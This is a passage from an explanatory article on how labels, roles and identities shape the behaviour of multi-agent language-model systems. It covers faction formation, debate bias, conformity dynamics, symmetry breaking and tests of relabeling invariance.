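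One test divides the average weight between agents with the same label by the average weight between agents with different labels. Pairs that never wrote to each other count as zero, so a higher ratio can mean that agents contact others with their label more often, agree with them more, or both. With true labels and families of equal size, the ratio in nine-agent groups was about 2.5 in the election game and 4.7 in the exclusion game.

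In another test, a standard algorithm uses only the votes and contacts, not the labels, to divide the agents into communities that agree more with one another than with everyone else. The researchers then compare these communities with the labels on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means a perfect match. They report factions only when both kinds of evidence are statistically significant.

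The table shows the overlap for groups in which every family had the same number of agents.

| What the agents saw | Communities compared with | Election, 9 agents | Election, 25 agents | Exclusion, 9 agents | Exclusion, 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| True family names | True families | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Shuffled family names | Names shown | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
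| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours shown | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Factions appeared in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names and in none of the 12 without labels. When the names were shuffled, the factions followed the names. They also matched the true families in only two of these experiments, both with nine agents in families of four, three and two. Shuffling gave every agent a false name, and with these family sizes all members of one family had to get the same false name, so the two groupings overlapped.

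The reputation of model names cannot be the whole explanation for the factions, because factions also formed when agents had colour labels. In the bottom row, each colour covered agents from at least two model families, so it carried no information about the models. In the exclusion game, the colour factions were even clearer than the ones based on names.

Recognition of their own family's writing style does not seem to explain the agents' votes. The models did assign slightly higher probability to messages from their own family, much as AI judges find their family's texts more familiar. But when agents were given false family names, this pattern still followed the true families, while the votes followed the names. The models also correctly identified their own family only 35% of the time when the prompt contained no label. When it contained a false label, they repeated that label 78% of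 the time.

The agents' messages suggest how the factions formed. In 12-agent elections, about 60% of messages named a model family when true labels were visible, and none did when there were no labels. One Qwen model labeled "Gemma" described an election as "a race between the Qwen-led coalition and a unified GPT front". Nobody had told the agents to form coalitions, and none of them gained anything from a leader with the same label.

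However, the exclusion game may encourage factions by accident. The group wins once the number of remaining agents is no larger than the smallest family. With three families of three, the group wins when three agents remain, and an agent that can see the labels may notice that one family would fill those places exactly. The election game has no such coincidence, and its factions were weaker but still clear. The coincidence may therefore explain part of the difference between the games, but not the factions themselves.

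Even the "unlabeled" agents had individual numbers, such as agent_3, so identifiers alone did not split the groups along family lines. The labels that did were shared by several agents, unlike the unique labels that can help identical agents divide work.

### What the factions cost

Across the two games, true labels increased the number of rounds by an average of about 30% and the number of tokens the agents generated by 55%. The average success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The averages for rounds and success leave out the 25-agent exclusion game, which only 8 of 100 unlabeled groups and none of the labeled groups completed in time.

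| Task | Agents | Success, no labels | Success, true labels | Rounds, no labels | Rounds, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 17.3 | 18.8 |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 75% | 8.4 | 11.0 |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% | 64% | 12.6 | 14.5 |

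The voting rules may explain much of the delay. In a group of nine agents, a leader needs seven votes to win. If the group has split into three factions of three, two factions have only six votes, so the winner needs support from all three. A group of 25 in five equal factions needs 19 votes, which takes at least four factions. Reaching the threshold is easier in the exclusion game, at least at the start, because two factions of three have the six votes needed to remove a member of the third.

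For the science questions, the group elected a leader whose answer counted as the group's answer. Labels again produced factions, even though each question now had a correct answer and agents had a reason to follow whoever had it. A group also failed if it elected nobody, so the lower success rate does not necessarily mean that the agents reasoned less well.

Del Giudice and colleagues repeated the games without Gemma and with identical sampling settings for all models, and factions still formed. They did not test the large commercial models that companies would be most likely to use in such teams. Those models may be better at ignoring a label or at using it to build a coalition.

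### "Your opinion" and "other agents' opinions"

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A majority vote then decides the final answer. The prompt usually tells an agent which of the earlier answers was its own. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether this information changes which answer the agent chooses next.

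Their model of a debate starts with an agent that holds some amount of belief in each possible answer and picks an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. When the agent then sees its own earlier answer and a peer's, it adds an amount *w*(own) to the belief in the first and *w*(peer) to the belief in the second. If the two answers differ, the probabilities for its next answer are

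*P*(keep own answer) = (*a*(own) + *w*(own)) / *T*

*P*(adopt peer's answer) = (*a*(peer) + *w*(peer)) / *T*,

where *a* is the belief in each answer before the exchange and *T* is the total over all answers afterwards. Subtracting the upper line from the lower one gives

[(*a*(peer) − *a*(own)) + (*w*(peer) − *w*(own))] / *T*.

The left-hand difference reflects what the agent believed about the content. The right-hand one reflects only whose answer it was.

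Suppose an agent has 3 units of belief in its own answer and 2 in its peer's, and there are no other options. If it adds 1 unit for its own answer and 4 for its peer's, the totals are 4 and 6, so it switches 60% of the time. If its view of the question stays the same but it adds 2.5 units for each answer, the totals are 5.5 and 4.5, so it switches 45% of the time.

To equalise the additions, Choi and colleagues removed the labels that showed which answer was the agent's own. The standard prompt introduced one answer as "your most recent opinion" and the other as coming from other agents, while the anonymous prompt listed both in random order as opinions from agents. Each debate had five copies of one model, and each copy saw one peer's answer. The table shows what the agents did on professional medicine questions when the two answers differed.

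| Model | Marked: adopts peer's answer | Marked: keeps own | Unmarked: adopts peer's answer | Unmarked: keeps own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% | 19% | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 27% | 50% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62% | 38% | 51% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 39% | 39% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 49% | 41% | 48% |

The agents were copies of one model, so their answers were equally reliable on average and an agent had no good reason to prefer its peer's. Yet in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, the marks moved agents towards the peer's answer. In the other two, both with Mistral-7B, the marks moved agents towards their own answer. The shift towards the peer's answer is the reverse of the usual pattern when a judge scores a single text, where the mark "your own" raises the score.

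The standard prompt may explain some of the deference. It always put the agent's own answer first and the peer's last, just before the request to consider "these agents' opinions". The anonymous prompt removed the marks, but it also changed the order of the answers and the meaning of that request. Some of the measured effect could therefore be position bias, or obedience to an instruction to take the others into account. A prompt that kept the marks but randomised the order would separate these explanations.

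Without marks, an agent should be unable to tell from the prompt which answer was its own, so it should choose the two equally often. Most results were close to an even split. This reasoning doesn't easily explain the 16-point gap for Llama-3.1-8B, which may be due to chance or some other difference in the set-up.

Removing the marks made agents less likely to abandon a correct answer for a peer's wrong one. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medicine questions, the rate of such switches fell by 64%, while the rate of switches from a wrong answer to a right one fell by only 15%. But the accuracy of the group's final answers hardly changed in most tests. Choi and colleagues argue that this is expected because hiding the marks adds no evidence about which answer is right.

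The bias grew in the second round of debate, when agents responded to answers the marks had already influenced. It was smaller when four peers disagreed with an agent than when one did.

A label could also carry useful information, such as that a peer is an expert. The researchers tested this by assigning the agents different roles. Agents adopted the answer of a "Doctor" 52% of the time and that of a general "Assistant" 64% of the time. After anonymization, both rates fell by a third. Hiding the roles removed no useful information in this case, because both agents ran on the same model and were equally accurate on their own, at about 80%. In a team where one agent does know more, hiding its identity could remove a good reason to listen to it.

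### Assigned roles and explicit payoffs

Developers who simulate negotiations or policies often give each agent a role, such as "Government" or "Industrialist". *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) compares the influence of such roles with that of explicit payoffs.

Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chose between two actions. The industrialist, for example, could pollute or invest in clean production. A table listed each player's payoff for each of the 16 possible outcomes. In 41 of the 53 scenarios, the environmentally friendly outcome was a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could gain by changing only its own action. In the other 12, the equilibrium was the outcome in which the industrialist pollutes and nobody opposes it.

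In one debt-crisis scenario, polluting earned the industrialist between 9.5 and 15 points, depending on what the others did, while clean production earned at most 3. An agent that maximized only its own payoff would pollute regardless of what it expected the others to do.

The researchers varied whether agents saw a description of their role and whether they saw the payoffs. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B agents reached an equilibrium.

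| Role description | Payoffs | Scenarios where polluting is stable | Scenarios where the green outcome is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hidden | 0% | 89% |
| Yes | Shown | 0% | 75% |
| No | Hidden | 0% | 96% |
| No | Shown | 90% | 17% |

When the agents had role descriptions, they never reached the polluting equilibrium, even if they could see the payoffs. When they could see the payoffs but had no role descriptions, they reached it in 90% of runs, and the smaller Qwen model did so in 65%. Llama and Mistral models never reached it under any condition.

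Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that roles override incentives, and that agents respond to payoffs once the roles are removed. The right-hand column makes the second claim doubtful. An agent that responded correctly to the payoffs should have done well in both kinds of scenario, but without role descriptions Qwen2.5-32B reached only 17% in the green scenarios. A general tendency to choose the polluting set of actions would produce both numbers in the bottom row.

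The study also doesn't show what a role's name does by itself, because both conditions kept the names and one removed the descriptions. The prompt without descriptions also told agents to choose the best response to the others' expected actions, so that instruction may explain some of the change. The researchers also tried seven wordings of the roles, including one that mainly swapped names, such as "Business Leader" for "Industrialist". Across the seven, a typical scenario produced more than two different outcomes. But these results combine all the wordings, so they don't isolate the effect of the names, and some of the variation may come from random differences between repeated runs.

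A role may be a meaningful instruction, unlike a colour or a shuffled family name. The industrialist's description mentioned public scrutiny and the risk of harsh regulation as well as profit, so an agent that chose clean production for those reasons was arguably doing what the prompt asked. Relabeling invariance would only require the agent to behave the same when the role's name changes but its description stays the same. However, a designer who wants agents to follow the payoffs can't assume that a payoff table will outweigh the role.

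### How a slight preference becomes agreement

Labels on options can also have larger effects in a group than in a single agent. Suppose each agent, when alone, chooses option X over an equivalent option Y 52.5% of the time, a preference that would be hard to notice in one agent. In a majority vote among agents that choose independently, X wins about 69% of the time with 101 voters and 94% of the time with 1,001.

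If agents can see what others choose, most of them may end up making the same choice. Physicists describe a similar process in magnets, where each atom tends to point the same way as the others. Let *m* be the share of agents that choose X minus the share that choose Y, so that *m* is 1 if all choose X, −1 if all choose Y and 0 if they are evenly split. An agent's total pull towards X is *Jm* + *h*, where *h* is its built-in lean and *J* is the strength of the pull from the others. It chooses X with probability

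1 / (1 + e^(−2*β*(*Jm* + *h*))),

where *β* measures how firmly the pull determines the choice. At *β* = 0, agents choose at random. The group settles when the choices that agents make in response to *m* reproduce the same *m*, which gives

*m* = tanh(*β*(*Jm* + *h*)).

This is a mean-field equation, meaning that every agent responds to the average of the whole group. For *β* = 1 and *h* = 0.05, which corresponds to the lean of 52.5% above, the table shows where a group that starts evenly split will settle.

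| Pull of the others, *J* | *m* | Share choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 94% |

With the same individual lean, a weak pull has little effect on the group, while a strong one produces near agreement. At *J* = 1.5 the equation also has a stable solution at *m* = −0.83, where 92% choose Y. The group ends up mostly choosing X if more than about 45% choose X at first, and mostly choosing Y otherwise.

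Group size matters because early choices are partly random. If ten agents make their first choices independently, four or fewer will pick X about 32% of the time, which puts the group on course for Y. With 1,000 agents, the chance that fewer than 45% pick X is about one in a million. A large group therefore follows its members' lean almost every time, while a small one often does not. (The equation ignores later random changes, which can still move a small group from one side to the other.)

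### Groups that start from two arbitrary options

A study by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, found that most of the ten language models it tested tended to adopt whichever of two meaningless options was more popular in their group. The models came from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. ScienceAlert reports that every agent began with one of the options, then one agent at a time saw everyone else's choices and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority, but small differences could still grow until the whole group agreed.

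All ten models followed the same mathematical law, which also describes a magnet. They differed in one number, the "majority force", which measures how strongly an agent favors the popular choice and so corresponds to *J* and *β* in the equation.

Groups of Llama 3 70B agents could reach full agreement only up to a size of around 30. The limit was around 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. Such limits may exist because unanimity becomes less likely as a group grows. If every agent independently chooses X 94% of the time, ten agents will all choose it about half the time, but 100 agents will do so only about 0.2% of the time. Most of the larger group will still choose X, but reliable full agreement would need a stronger preference for X in each agent.

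De Marzo told ScienceAlert that later work had found tipping points, and that reversing the conditions that caused a shift does not simply undo it. The equation has the same property. At *J* = 1.5, a large group that has settled on Y will stay there even after most of its members would choose X on their own. It will switch only when an agent on its own would choose X about 60% of the time.

The same reasoning may apply to the factions in the voting games. If a shared label strengthens the pull between some agents and weakens it between others, each faction can settle on its own candidate. But nobody has fitted this equation to those games.

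### Larger groups can create or reverse a preference

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that meet in random pairs and never see the whole group. In each meeting, both agents choose one of two words at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five meetings, and the prompt lists the words in random order.

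Such an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. For each memory, the researchers recorded the probability that a model would choose each word. They could then simulate groups of thousands of agents without calling the model again, and the simulations closely matched groups run with real model calls. They did this for 11 pairs of words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B.

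The words, such as "White" and "African" or "her" and "his", have meanings, and the researchers chose them because language models often show social bias on them. But either word works equally well for matching a partner, so a consistent preference for one is still a label effect in this game.

Individual GPT-4o agents showed no preference between "White" and "African" before their first meeting, but groups of these agents did. The table shows what share of the groups that reached agreement chose "African".

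| Agents in the group | Groups that agreed on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In other cases, groups strengthened or reversed a preference their members already had. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually agreed on "gay". Which option a group chose also depended on the model. The four models started with nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of 24 Phi-4 or QwQ-32B agents tended to agree on "her", and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents on "his".

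The magnet equation can explain only the strengthening. With no built-in lean (*h* = 0), X and Y are interchangeable in the equation, so it cannot explain a preference for either. The language models differed because their lean changed with their memory. An agent that starts neutral may still switch to one word more readily than the other after meeting partners who used both. In a large group, these small differences accumulate over many meetings. Flint and colleagues therefore used equations that track the share of agents with each possible memory, and these predicted the results for large groups.

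Testing one agent before any interaction would have missed GPT-4o's preference and indicated the wrong one for Llama. Testing a small group could also mislead, because the group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents (Llama choosing between "short" and "tall") to around 10,000 (QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White").

Group size had a different effect here than in De Marzo's study, where large groups failed to agree. This is probably because the agents saw different information. In the pair game, an agent whose last five meetings all used the same word will usually repeat it, however large the group is, so a group that fully agrees can stay in agreement. Still, large Llama groups often never came to choose between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more", and kept using both words.

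## When do identical agents need labels to divide work?

Identical agents need something to tell them apart whenever they have to do different things. A label does this reliably only if the agents also share a rule for using it to decide who does what. In a test where two copies of a model had to divide eight targets, they rarely finished without labels and nearly always finished with them. Numbers worked almost as well as role names.

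### Why identical agents cannot split a task

Suppose two copies of a program must split two jobs between them. If both start in the same state, receive the same input and never act at random, they choose the same job. Trying again does not help, because both detect the same collision and respond to it in the same way. Computer scientists use the term "symmetry breaking" for getting identical copies to act differently.

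Sending messages does not help either. In leader election, a standard version of the problem, exactly one processor in a network has to declare itself the leader. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that no single deterministic program can guarantee this on a ring of indistinguishable processors. The textbook chapter *Leader Election* gives a short proof. All the processors start in the same state, so they send and receive the same messages and do the same computation. They therefore end each round in the same state, and if one declares itself the leader, they all do.

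The proof fails if the network is uneven, as in a star, where the processor at the centre has more neighbours than the rest. It also fails if each processor has a unique ID. Itai and Rodeh note in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* that the processor with the highest ID can then become the leader.

### How far chance helps

Identical agents can also separate by choosing at random. Suppose *N* agents each pick one of *K* tasks, without seeing one another's picks, and all draw from the same probability distribution. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that the probability that they all pick different tasks is at most

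(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

The agents reach this limit when they are equally likely to choose each task. The second agent chooses a different task from the first with probability 1 − 1/*K*, the third avoids both earlier tasks with probability 1 − 2/*K*, and so on. The limit is 7/8, or 0.875, for two agents with eight tasks, and 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/4, or about 0.094, for four agents with four tasks.

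As long as the agents share a distribution, changing the model, prompt or temperature cannot beat the limit. Language models will usually fall short of it because they pick some tasks more often than others. If two agents each pick task A 65% of the time and each of the other seven tasks 5% of the time, they collide in 44% of cases instead of 12.5%.

Agents that notice a collision and can try again do much better. Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026) analyse a rule called musical chairs in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*. Players receive a reward only when nobody else picks the same option, so each player picks at random until rewarded and then keeps that option. With two players and two options, each round has an even chance of separating them, so they are still colliding after ten rounds in only about one in 1,000 games.

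If agents can send messages, they can draw random numbers and compare them. In Itai and Rodeh's simplest algorithm, each of *a* active processors becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. If there is only one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay active for the next phase, and if there are none, all the active processors try again. On a large ring, choosing a leader takes about 2.44 phases on average.

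*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) builds a similar step into a neural network that controls several agents. In a game where two agents had to choose different actions, ordinary copies succeeded about half the time, no better than coin flips. Agents that each broadcast a random number and used the resulting ranking succeeded every time.

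Without labels, identical agents need separate random numbers to divide work. If they all see the same number, they still act alike, as happened when Ezaki and colleagues gave a whole group one ID. With labels, a shared random number is enough. Zhang and colleagues explain that the agents can use it to shuffle the jobs in the same way, and then agent 1 takes the first job on the shuffled list, agent 2 the second, and so on.

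### A label and a rule for using it

Yuan and colleagues tested language models on a task that isolates this problem. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B, with reasoning turned off, saw the same eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, and had ten steps to collect them all. They chose at the same time and could not communicate. In the competitive setting, agents that chose the same ball collided and got nothing. In the cooperative setting, they got a ball only if both chose it. In the mixed setting, each rule applied to four of the balls. The agents' prompts differed only in one line, which called one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower".

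Role names such as "Leader" did not help on their own because they don't specify which ball an agent should take. In a preliminary test at temperature 0, the pair never finished the competitive task, with or without the names. Both agents reached for the same obvious ball, collided, and revised their choices in the same way.

Developers often have each agent predict what the others will do and then choose its best response, an approach called Theory of Mind. Identical agents can still collide when they do this. If each expects the other to take the red ball, both may go for the blue one. In the competitive setting, the agents correctly predicted each other's next choice only about 30% of the time.

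In Yuan and colleagues' own method, Theory of Scene, each agent works out whether a target needs one agent or both, and puts the targets in an order that the other agent can also derive. If a target needs both agents, they go for the first one in that order, and if each target needs only one, they divide the list by role. The table shows how often the pair collected everything in time, over 150 attempts per setting. The agents had the role names under every method.

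| Method | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful target | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Predict the other agent | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Reject arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 53.3% |
| Divide the work by role | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The researchers then kept the procedure and changed only the labels.

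| Labels | Competitive, temperature 0 | Competitive, temperature 0.7 | Mixed, temperature 0 | Mixed, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 8.0% | 28.0% |
| A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

In the cooperative setting, every version succeeded 100% of the time because agents that only have to agree do not need to be told apart. In the other settings, a label alone did not help, and a procedure alone helped very little.

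A label works by giving the agents different distributions over the targets. The agents can be sure to avoid collisions only if their distributions don't overlap, and sure to meet only if their distributions are identical. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the distributions of agents that divided the work by role differed by 0.78 on their first competitive step and by 0 on their first cooperative step. For agents that predicted each other, the differences were 0.33 and 0.05.

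Ten steps is a generous limit, though. Two agents that chose evenly at random among the remaining balls would finish the competitive task within the limit about 98% of the time, since they could collide six times and still finish. The agents without labels and the agents that predicted each other both did far worse, partly because they do not choose evenly. Labels would still save time, because a random pair needs 5.7 steps on average and a perfect division takes four. Random choice would work poorly in the cooperative task, where the two agents would pick the same ball on the first step only one time in eight.

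The researchers designed both the procedure and the test, and the procedure distinguishes kinds of target that include the two in the test, which probably inflates the result. But the procedure also beat prediction on two existing benchmarks. In one, five agents harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. The resource survived for 85% of the rounds with the procedure and 32% with prediction. With 100 agents, the sustainable share is half a unit each, but agents can take only whole units. The resource lasts only if half of the agents take one unit and the other half take nothing, so even a group that aims to be fair has to tell its members apart.

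The order of a list can also separate agents by accident. When the researchers reversed the list of targets for one of the two agents, the success rate of choosing the most useful target rose from 41% to 95% in the competitive setting, because each agent went for the top of its own list. In the cooperative setting, success fell from 97% to zero because the same position bias separated agents that needed to meet. Agents that divided the work by role still succeeded 99% and 93% of the time in the two settings, often by sorting the targets by name.

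### Electing leaders and choosing colours

Agents that can talk still have to agree on a procedure. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gave networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents a few rounds to exchange messages with their neighbours. In the consensus task, all the agents had to give the same value, 0 or 1. In leader election, exactly one agent had to declare itself leader. In coloring, each agent had to pick a group that none of its neighbours picked. The table shows the share of networks that succeeded.

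| Model | Consensus | Leader election | Coloring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99% | 86% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 19% | 14% |

Every agent had a unique first name, so a group could have elected the agent whose name came first in the alphabet. Most of these models managed an election, but coloring was much harder. Many agents have to coordinate at once so that each is in a different group from its neighbours, and a single clash counts as a failure. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% of neighbouring pairs were in different groups, but only 62% of networks had no clashes. Newer models may do better.

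The transcripts show agents making the same choices as one another, much as identical programs do. In one network, several agents saw that too many of them had chosen Group 2, and all moved to Group 3 together. In another, an agent running on o4-mini tried to create a ranking by announcing that its priority was 42 and asking its neighbours for theirs. Two of them answered 17. Models tend to pick certain "random" numbers more often than others, so this method can produce ties. Some agents also did not follow the ranking.

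*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could not message each other. It placed 3, 5 or 11 agents in a ring, gave them two colours to choose from, and asked each to differ from its neighbours. With an odd number of agents, the best possible result is one matching pair of neighbours. If all the agents start with the same colour and all switch to avoid a match, they match again, and this can go on forever.

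The researchers scored each group from 0% (no better than the start) to 100% (the best possible result throughout). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 58% and 73%, depending on the size of the ring, and the small GPT-4.1 Nano scored between 1% and 4%. o3 did worse than a simple program that updated its colour with a well-chosen fixed probability of 0.3, which scored between 75% and 83%. However, o3 was better at leaving a good arrangement alone.

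In their private notes, the o3 agents arrived at rules such as waiting a turn before switching. If every agent waited at the same time, the ring would stay symmetric, so the rule presumably worked because the agents ran at temperature 1 and adopted it at different moments. In one five-agent ring, three agents held their colours while the other two kept switching, which ended the loop.

In a small additional trial, GPT-5.1 found a rule that uses the agents' ID numbers, which the prompts had always included. Under this rule, when all the colours match, the agent with the smallest ID switches and the others stay. The smaller o3-mini never escaped the loop on a three-agent ring by itself, but it did in two of three trials when the prompt included o3's notes. As in Yuan and colleagues' test, a written procedure helped agents that had not found one themselves.

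### Conventions between strangers

The rule "the agent with the smallest ID switches" works only if every agent follows it. "The agent with the largest ID switches" would work just as well, but a group that mixes the two rules can still fail. Agents from different developers may not settle on the same rule, even if copies of one model would.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by playing with a copy of itself (self-play) settles on one of the 1-point levers and always scores 1 in training. A partner trained separately has probably settled on a different one. Two such strangers match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 if both chose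 the tenth lever, the only one they can both single out without a shared name for it.

Other-Play trains an agent to find such choices. It maximises

E_φ [*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂))],

where *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the two agents' strategies, *J* is their expected score, and *φ* is a random renaming of moves and situations that leaves the game itself unchanged. The average is over all such renamings. A strategy of always pulling lever 3 now meets a partner that is equally likely to pull any of the nine 1-point levers, so it averages 0.11. No renaming can turn the 0.9 lever into another lever, so choosing it still scores 0.9. In the experiment, separately trained Other-Play agents all chose the 0.9 lever, while separately trained self-play agents failed to coordinate.

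Other-Play therefore teaches agents to ignore names that their partner may not share. This works in the lever game because one lever is different from the rest. When agents have to divide identical jobs, there may be no such difference, and agents that refuse every arbitrary rule then can't decide who does which job. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) introduced the self-check used in the "reject arbitrary conventions" method. The check makes an agent drop any action based on a convention that could just as well be reversed. The method had the lowest average of the four in Yuan and colleagues' table, and they report that its agents never committed to a division.

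Agents trained to avoid conventions also do badly with partners that use them, as *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out. One remedy is to tell everyone the convention in advance. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents a written description of the conventions people use in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The agents then wrote programs that played better with an unfamiliar bot than earlier methods did.

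### Swapping labels should not change the result

A group of agents can need labels to divide work and still satisfy relabeling invariance. A label may settle who does what, as long as the quality of the group's result stays the same when the agents trade labels.

| Labels | Agent 1 takes | Agent 2 takes | Balls collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is Leader | Red | Blue | Both |
| Agent 2 is Leader | Blue | Red | Both |

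This division is equivariant: if *F*(*x*) is the division of work that results from the labels *x*, and *σ* swaps the two agents, then *F*(*σx*) = *σF*(*x*). If the quality *Q* of the result does not depend on which agent does which job, then *Q*(*σF*(*x*)) = *Q*(*F*(*x*)), and therefore

*Q*(*F*(*σx*)) = *Q*(*F*(*x*)).

If the agents are exact copies whose prompts differ only in the label, swapping the labels doesn't affect how well the group does, apart from chance, because it only changes which copy plays which part. If the agents differ, a swap can matter, and labels should be assigned arbitrarily only if it doesn't. For example, if one agent runs on a stronger model, the group may do better with that agent as leader, so the label carries information. Yuan and colleagues also paired their main model with two others, and the pairs succeeded 98 to 100% of the time on average. But the main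 model was agent A0 in every pair they report, so we can't tell from these results whether swapping the labels would matter.

The wording of the labels can affect how well even exact copies perform. "A0" and "A1" distinguish two agents just as well as "Leader" and "Follower" do, but at temperature 0, using them instead lowered competitive success from 100% to 92.7% and raised the share of wasted steps from 9% to 24%. Equivariance under swaps does not rule out this effect.

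An equivariant division can also be unfair. If one job brings a higher reward, the agent with a certain label gets it every time, which matters when the agents act for different people. Patil and colleagues' agents draw new random numbers at every step, so no agent keeps the same rank for long.

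## How can a label effect be tested?

To test for a label effect, a researcher gives a system the same cases under different labels and checks whether its decisions change more often than when the cases are rerun with the same labels. The researcher should report how often decisions change and which label or position the changed decisions favour. A test that finds no significant difference does not show that labels have no effect, because it may have been too weak to detect one.

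A sound test follows five steps.

1. Write down, before collecting data, which changes should make no difference to the decision.
2. Build a set of relabelings in which every option gets every label or position equally often.
3. Send the unchanged request as many times as there are relabelings.
4. Translate each answer back into the thing it stands for, and only then compare answers.
5. Report how often decisions change, how much of that the unchanged requests explain, and where the changed decisions lean.

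### Choosing the changes

De Zarzà and colleagues wrote eight versions of each of 19 science and mathematics problems. One was an exact copy, to measure how much answers varied when the same problem was repeated. Six reworded, reordered, lengthened, shortened or reframed the problem without changing its answer. The last added a contrast with another scenario or a common mistake, and served as a control because it did not strictly preserve the meaning. Including a change that ought to matter helps check any such test, because if that change has no effect either, the software may be sending the wrong text.

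*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to the design of a simulation with several agents, such as who can talk to whom, from changes to how the prompt presents that design, such as the order of equivalent instructions. Only changes to the presentation test invariance, which means that results stay the same when the design does.

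Simply reordering the answer options can change a question's meaning. For example, "all of the above" has nothing to refer to if it moves to the top of the list. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found 78 questions with options like this in a sample of 1,140 from MMLU.

Options like "all of the above" can also produce what looks like a position bias. Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini score each option separately, so the model never saw a list. An option of this kind was the correct answer to 41 of the questions, and in 37 of them it was D. The model's accuracy on questions with the answer at D was 77.4%, and it rose to 82.6% without these 41 questions. Its apparent trouble with D came from having to judge "all of the above" without seeing the other options.

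### Balancing the relabelings

Trying every order takes too much computation as the number of options grows, so researchers test a selection. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) describes the usual ones: the original order and its reverse, all rotations of the list, or a random sample. With four options, the four rotations put every option in every place once. With only the original order and its reverse, the option that starts at A appears only at A and D.

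Separating the effect of a label from the effect of its position takes more care. *Where You Put It Matters* (2026), a study of models that listen to audio, gives five recordings the identifiers ZK, QV, HN, BF and JM. Each identifier moves with its recording, so the correct answer is the same in every order. The orders form a Latin square, meaning that each recording appears in each position exactly once. The researchers draw the identifiers and the orders from separate random sources, so a bias toward "ZK" will not systematically coincide with a bias toward the first position. This balancing has limits, because a recording's neighbours and the amount of audio before it still change with the order.

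The number of option orders tested affects the measured flip rate. In *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026), models answered questions about videos with the options in ten orders. Questions with three options have only six possible orders, and the ten covered all of them, so their flip rate of 63.5% is exact. For questions with four or five options, ten orders give only a lower bound, because an untested order might change the answer. Flip rates are comparable only when they are measured with the same number of orders.

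### Repeating requests and reading answers

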